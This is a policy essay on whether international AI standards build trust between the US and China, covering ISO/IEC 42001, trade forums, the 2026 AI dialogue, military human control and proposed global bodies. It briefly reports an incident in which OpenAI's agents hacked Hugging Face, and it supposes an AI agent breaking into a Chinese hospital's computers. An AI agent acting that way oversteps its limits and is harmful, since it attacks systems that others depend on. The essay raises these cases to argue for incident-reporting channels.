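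Voluntary standards work well when customers or courts give companies a reason to follow them. Colorado tried to create such a reason with its 2024 AI law. As passed, the law offered a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected their violations, but legislators postponed it the next year. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) compares the EU, Colorado and China and concludes that voluntary ISO standards are weak on enforcement in places like Colorado, where a state law contrasts with federal deregulation. It recommends compulsory risk audits.

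A Chinese official can buy the American edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and confirm that it matches the Chinese one, but cannot learn from it which American laboratories follow the standard.

### No count of certificates

If thousands of companies in both countries held certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, each government would at least know that organisations outside the committee were using the standard.

No reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by country appears to be public. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 16 standards from ISO's yearly survey of certificates, and 42001 is not among them. The evidence for individual countries comes mostly from companies that sell certification. In July 2024, for example, the Swiss certifier SGS (2024) announced its first certificate for the standard in Asia, which it called the first in China.

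Certificates from 2024 were also issued before the ISO and IEC rules for certifiers, so the audits behind them may vary considerably in quality. A count of certificates by country would still be useful, especially if ISO separated AI developers from the banks, hospitals and other organisations that only use AI. Certificates held by Chinese hospitals, however many, would not show how Chinese laboratories train their most capable models.

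### Shallow agreement or local detail

This record may mean that rivals agree only while agreement requires little of them. That would explain why the United States and China both adopted 42001 unchanged. When a text deals more directly with specific risks and controls, as TS 25568 does, even the country that leads it prepares a different version for itself. If so, identical adoption mostly shows that a standard requires little. However, the sample is small, and TS 25568 is unfinished.

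The other reading is that countries with different laws can share a framework but need their own details. Sankaran recommends this approach, with regional annexes to ISO standards. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that European standards should reuse international clauses where they can, but need precise text of their own where EU law has no international counterpart. Europe's experience supports them. Its experts wrote EN 18286 and the draft of EN 18228 because of the AI Act, although many of the same countries had helped to write the ISO texts. The separate standards are not evidence that Germany, for example, distrusts ISO.

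Whether a difference matters to a rival depends on which part of the standard it is in. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards set the test method and sector standards set the passing result, since a hospital can tolerate fewer errors than a company that moderates online comments. States could similarly agree on a test method and each set their own passing result. In the Munich example, German and Chinese laboratories would measure the two rejection rates the same way and report 12% and 4%, and each government would decide whether the results were acceptable. Either government could then use the other's report.

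The three texts on AI risk share a framework, but they do not yet agree closely enough for one state to rely on the other's findings. They differ on what counts as a risk and on how much risk to accept. These differences are mainly a nuisance for companies that sell a hiring tool in several markets, but they would be serious for a model that could help make a biological weapon. A laboratory that counted only the risk to its own objectives might weigh its legal costs against its expected sales, when the other government wanted to know how many people the model could harm.

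The two Chinese-led texts on generative AI will provide a better test once both are public, and foreign governments will be able to compare them using a good translation, without inspectors. If the national version keeps the international list of risks and the checks for them, and changes mainly the references to Chinese law, the case for local detail will look much stronger. If it drops risks that other countries care about, or replaces the checks with ones that only Chinese laboratories can run, foreign governments should expect little from China's agreement to the next text.

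## What AI standards have done in talks between governments

Officials who deal with technical rules discuss AI standards in trade and telecommunications forums. The most important AI talks of 2026, between the United States and China, involved much more senior officials. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government mentioned technical standards in its public statements about these agreements.

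### Questions in the WTO committee

Governments question each other's product rules in the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, which is open to every member. A government planning a technical regulation has to notify the others if the rule departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade. The others normally get 60 days to comment. If the government's replies don't satisfy them, they can raise a "specific trade concern" at a committee meeting, where the government has to explain its rule in front of the other members.

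The EU notified the WTO of its proposed AI Act in November 2021, nearly three years before the Act entered into force. This gave foreign governments time to ask what the requirements for high-risk systems would mean for their exporters. But the WTO committee where governments raise such questions can't order a government to change a rule. A member can start a formal dispute, though the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

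It is hard to find a case where the committee changed an AI rule. The EU did not cite foreign objections when it postponed the Act's main duties in 2026.

The procedure can still make governments more predictable. Suppose China made its grading scheme for smart phones and televisions compulsory. South Korea could ask in the committee why China had not used an international standard, and Chinese officials would be expected to reply. South Korea would learn China's official reason, but not whether Chinese laboratories would grade a Korean phone fairly.

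### APEC's meeting in Dalian

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) has 21 member economies, including the United States, China and Russia. Its subcommittee on standards met in Dalian, China, on 21 and 22 August 2026, with more than 70 delegates from member economies, regional bodies and international standards organisations. China had put AI and clean energy on the agenda.

China Daily's *APEC eyes need for standards to cover AI* (2026) quotes the subcommittee's vice-chair, Byung Goo Kang, as saying it was "important to build trust among the economies". He expected new kinds of AI regulation and wanted members to exchange information on standards and conformity assessment. He said mutual recognition looked very good, but in practice many barriers kept economies from accepting each other's test reports and certificates. The head of Russia's standards agency, Anton Shalaev, wanted "very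 unified rules" for new technologies such as AI.

Kang was talking about whether a regulator in one economy will rely on a laboratory in another. This is similar to trust between states, but the subcommittee deals with trade, so a mistake would usually put a faulty product on the market rather than cause a military disadvantage.

The delegates reaffirmed that standards help trade and reviewed their current projects. China Daily does not report that they agreed on an AI standard or that any economy promised to accept another's AI tests.

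There was little follow-up. In a joint text issued in Shenzhen on 19 November, APEC leaders promised to "strengthen cooperation on standards and conformity assessment procedures" in general, in a paragraph that also covers transport and business travel (APEC, 2026). The paragraph on digital technologies commends an APEC AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 but does not mention standards. APEC's commitments are voluntary, so no member has to act on what its delegates heard in Dalian.

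### ITU, the UN and China's proposed organisation

ITU has produced the clearest agreement between governments about AI standards. At its standards assembly in New Delhi in October 2024, the member states adopted their first resolution on the subject, which supports ITU's work on AI in telecommunications. Rival governments could accept the resolution easily because it organises work and does not restrict anyone's models. In December 2025, ITU, ISO and IEC held a summit on AI standards in Seoul and issued a joint statement in which the three organisations, but not their members' governments, promised more attention to human rights, among other things.

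The UN General Assembly created a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. All UN members can take part, and companies and researchers can contribute. The first meeting was due in Geneva in July 2026, alongside ITU's yearly AI summit, and the second is due in New York in 2027. Governments can use the dialogue to compare their approaches to AI governance, but it can't make binding rules.

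China and the United States disagree about whether the UN should have this role. A month after the General Assembly's decision, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Xinhua's Japanese service reported on 28 September 2026 that China's foreign ministry stressed the UN's "central role". The ministry also said it was ready to continue AI talks with Washington.

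China has also proposed its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai, the likely headquarters, in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. In the action plan released with the proposal, China called for technical standards to go through ITU, ISO and IEC, so the new organisation would not necessarily write its own. It could help poorer countries apply existing standards, such as by training their testers.

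The organisation can do little for trust between China and the United States unless Washington joins it or at least uses its work. Xi does not seem to have pressed Trump on this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of their meeting in Shenzhen in November, does not mention the organisation.

### The US-China dialogue

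Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has led the American side of the AI talks with China. In May 2026, as the two governments discussed safeguards for the most powerful models, he said that Washington would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "then roll those out to the world". The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* adds that he didn't think the talks would happen if China were ahead in AI. People who see standards as a contest would expect the leading country to talk this way. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that Bessent wanted China to accept American practices rather than help write common ones.

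The trade arrangements that Trump and Xi made in Beijing that month seemed to leave out AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes their new Board of Trade as a way to manage less sensitive trade, with AI, advanced chips and military technology "outside the room".

In September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal did not cover American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

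Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. The table also includes what each side said after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
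| **Name of the talks** | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Next round** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Warning channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Human control** | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |
| **Technical standards for AI** | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

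"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said the United States and China had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is unlikely to confuse anyone, but the two governments published different names for the subject within a day of each other, even though experts from both countries had helped write an international standard that defines AI terms.

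Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), they made no commitment to slow AI development, and he warned that their interests "will not always coincide".

The exchange on testing is the part closest to standards work. If American and Chinese officials found that they tested models for hacking ability differently, for example, they could ask SC 42 for a common method or write one themselves. Bessent has not said they plan to do either, and officials can describe their tests to each other for years without changing them.

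It isn't clear whether the November round took place. On 17 November it was still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate session of the dialogue. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

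### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global AI regulation and warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks.

Trump's position allows voluntary standards but limits what they could achieve. If following a standard means a company must give something up, somebody has to enforce it, and Trump opposes a global enforcer.

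The most concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the same interview, he also described the agreement as meaning that no major military operation should begin without a human. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes all three versions.

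These versions do not mean the same thing. Suppose an officer approves an attack on an airfield, and software then picks 40 aircraft and sends a drone to each without further approval. The attack satisfies the third version because a human started it. It breaks the first because the software made 40 military decisions on its own. Whether it breaks the second depends on what counts as "autonomous" and "major".

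The Chinese account mentions Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement. A week after Bessent spoke, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The understanding appears to go further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in Lima in November 2024. That agreement covered only nuclear weapons, and China had been reluctant to say even that publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The progress came from meetings between leaders, and standards bodies had no visible part in it.

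### What the EU and Canada propose

The European Commission renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, citing the *Financial Times*). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss it with Congress, though she expected this to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argues that incidents such as the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

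The choice of forum matters for rivals because China and Russia belong to the G20 and the UN but not to the G7. China could at best react to a G7 text.

Neither von der Leyen nor Virkkunen is reported to have given standards bodies a task in such a pact. If the pact required tests before release, someone would have to specify them, and the EU would have little to offer while it has no harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

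Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In an open letter, the research groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to support the proposal and to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. Uuk's summary of the letter includes no request to standards bodies either.

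The proposal's name resembles the Financial Stability Board's, which the G20 set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired that board from 2011 to 2018, so he may have it in mind as a model. The board's members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The international bodies that write banking and securities standards also belong to it. The board has no legal power over countries, but its members review how well each member country applies the standards.

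A similar board for AI could fill a gap. Delegates to SC 42 agree on a text, but no government has to tell the others whether its laboratories follow it. In yearly reviews, American and Chinese officials could each ask how many of the other country's developers had certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and what the auditors had found. The reviews would rely heavily on what each government chose to report, so they would not catch a secret project. They would still be the first regular occasion for rivals to answer to each other about AI standards. It is uncertain whether Canada intends any of this, and Trump's objection to global rules makes American membership doubtful.

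### What standards bodies leave out

Military AI is the largest subject that civilian standards bodies mostly avoid. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so JTC 21 has no reason to write harmonised standards for them. The UN also limited its AI dialogue to civilian matters. SC 42's standards are general enough for an army to use, but they don't specify how much control an officer must have over a weapon.

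Armed forces rely on technical standards, but they write them with allies or alone. NATO members agree on common standards so that their equipment works together, and China has its own series of military standards. Because these standards help one side fight more effectively, a government has little reason to write them with a country it might have to fight, and showing a rival how a weapon works could be dangerous.

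Diplomats could still use some of the civilian committees' vocabulary. To settle what "involved" means in the airfield example, they could start from the China-led SC 42 specification on controllability. They would then have to negotiate the terms that matter, such as whether a human must approve each target, and find a way to check compliance without opening their weapons to inspection.

Standards are also poorly suited to settling disputes over who may use what. American companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025. A standards committee could define distillation, or agree on a format for hidden marks that help a company recognise its own model's text. But the dispute is mainly about whether the Chinese companies had a right to use the outputs and how much they gained.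 Those are questions for courts and governments, and a committee that needs consensus between the accusers and the accused would probably avoid them.

Export controls are also outside the committees' reach. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent also called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them. Chinese officials deciding how far to rely on the United States would probably give such measures much more weight than the two countries' work in SC 42.

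### Warning channels and the pace of standards

China and the United States agreed on a channel for AI incidents within a week of discussing the American proposal in New York, whereas agreement on the standard ISO/IEC 42001 took more than four years. At the September summit where they agreed on the channel, they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

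It is less certain that the AI channel works yet. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would justify a warning, or what would happen after one. Leaders can announce a channel without settling these details, but its operators need instructions that cover them.

Suppose an American AI agent broke into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. The company behind the agent might notice first and tell the American government. Officials there would have to decide whether a break-in at one hospital was serious enough to call Beijing. Chinese officials would want to know which systems the agent had reached, whether it was still running and how to shut it out. If the Americans left out the last point, or used "contained" to mean only that the company had stopped the agent's main process, the Chinese might wrongly assume the danger was over.

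The United States and the Soviet Union solved a simpler version of this problem when they set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. An annex to the agreement specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the teleprinters each side would supply to the other. The two governments negotiated the technical rules they needed directly instead of waiting for a standards body, and the link opened about ten weeks after they signed.

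Washington and Beijing could do the same with a short form for AI incidents. They could also borrow from SC 42's project on incident reporting once it produces a usable text. A standard would help most with the form's fields, which are the same no matter who fills it in. The threshold for a warning is a political choice, because a lower threshold would force each government to admit more of its own failures.

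Even a well-designed channel fails if one side does not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. A common form for reporting AI incidents would not have changed that decision, but it would make a warning easier to understand when both sides want to talk.
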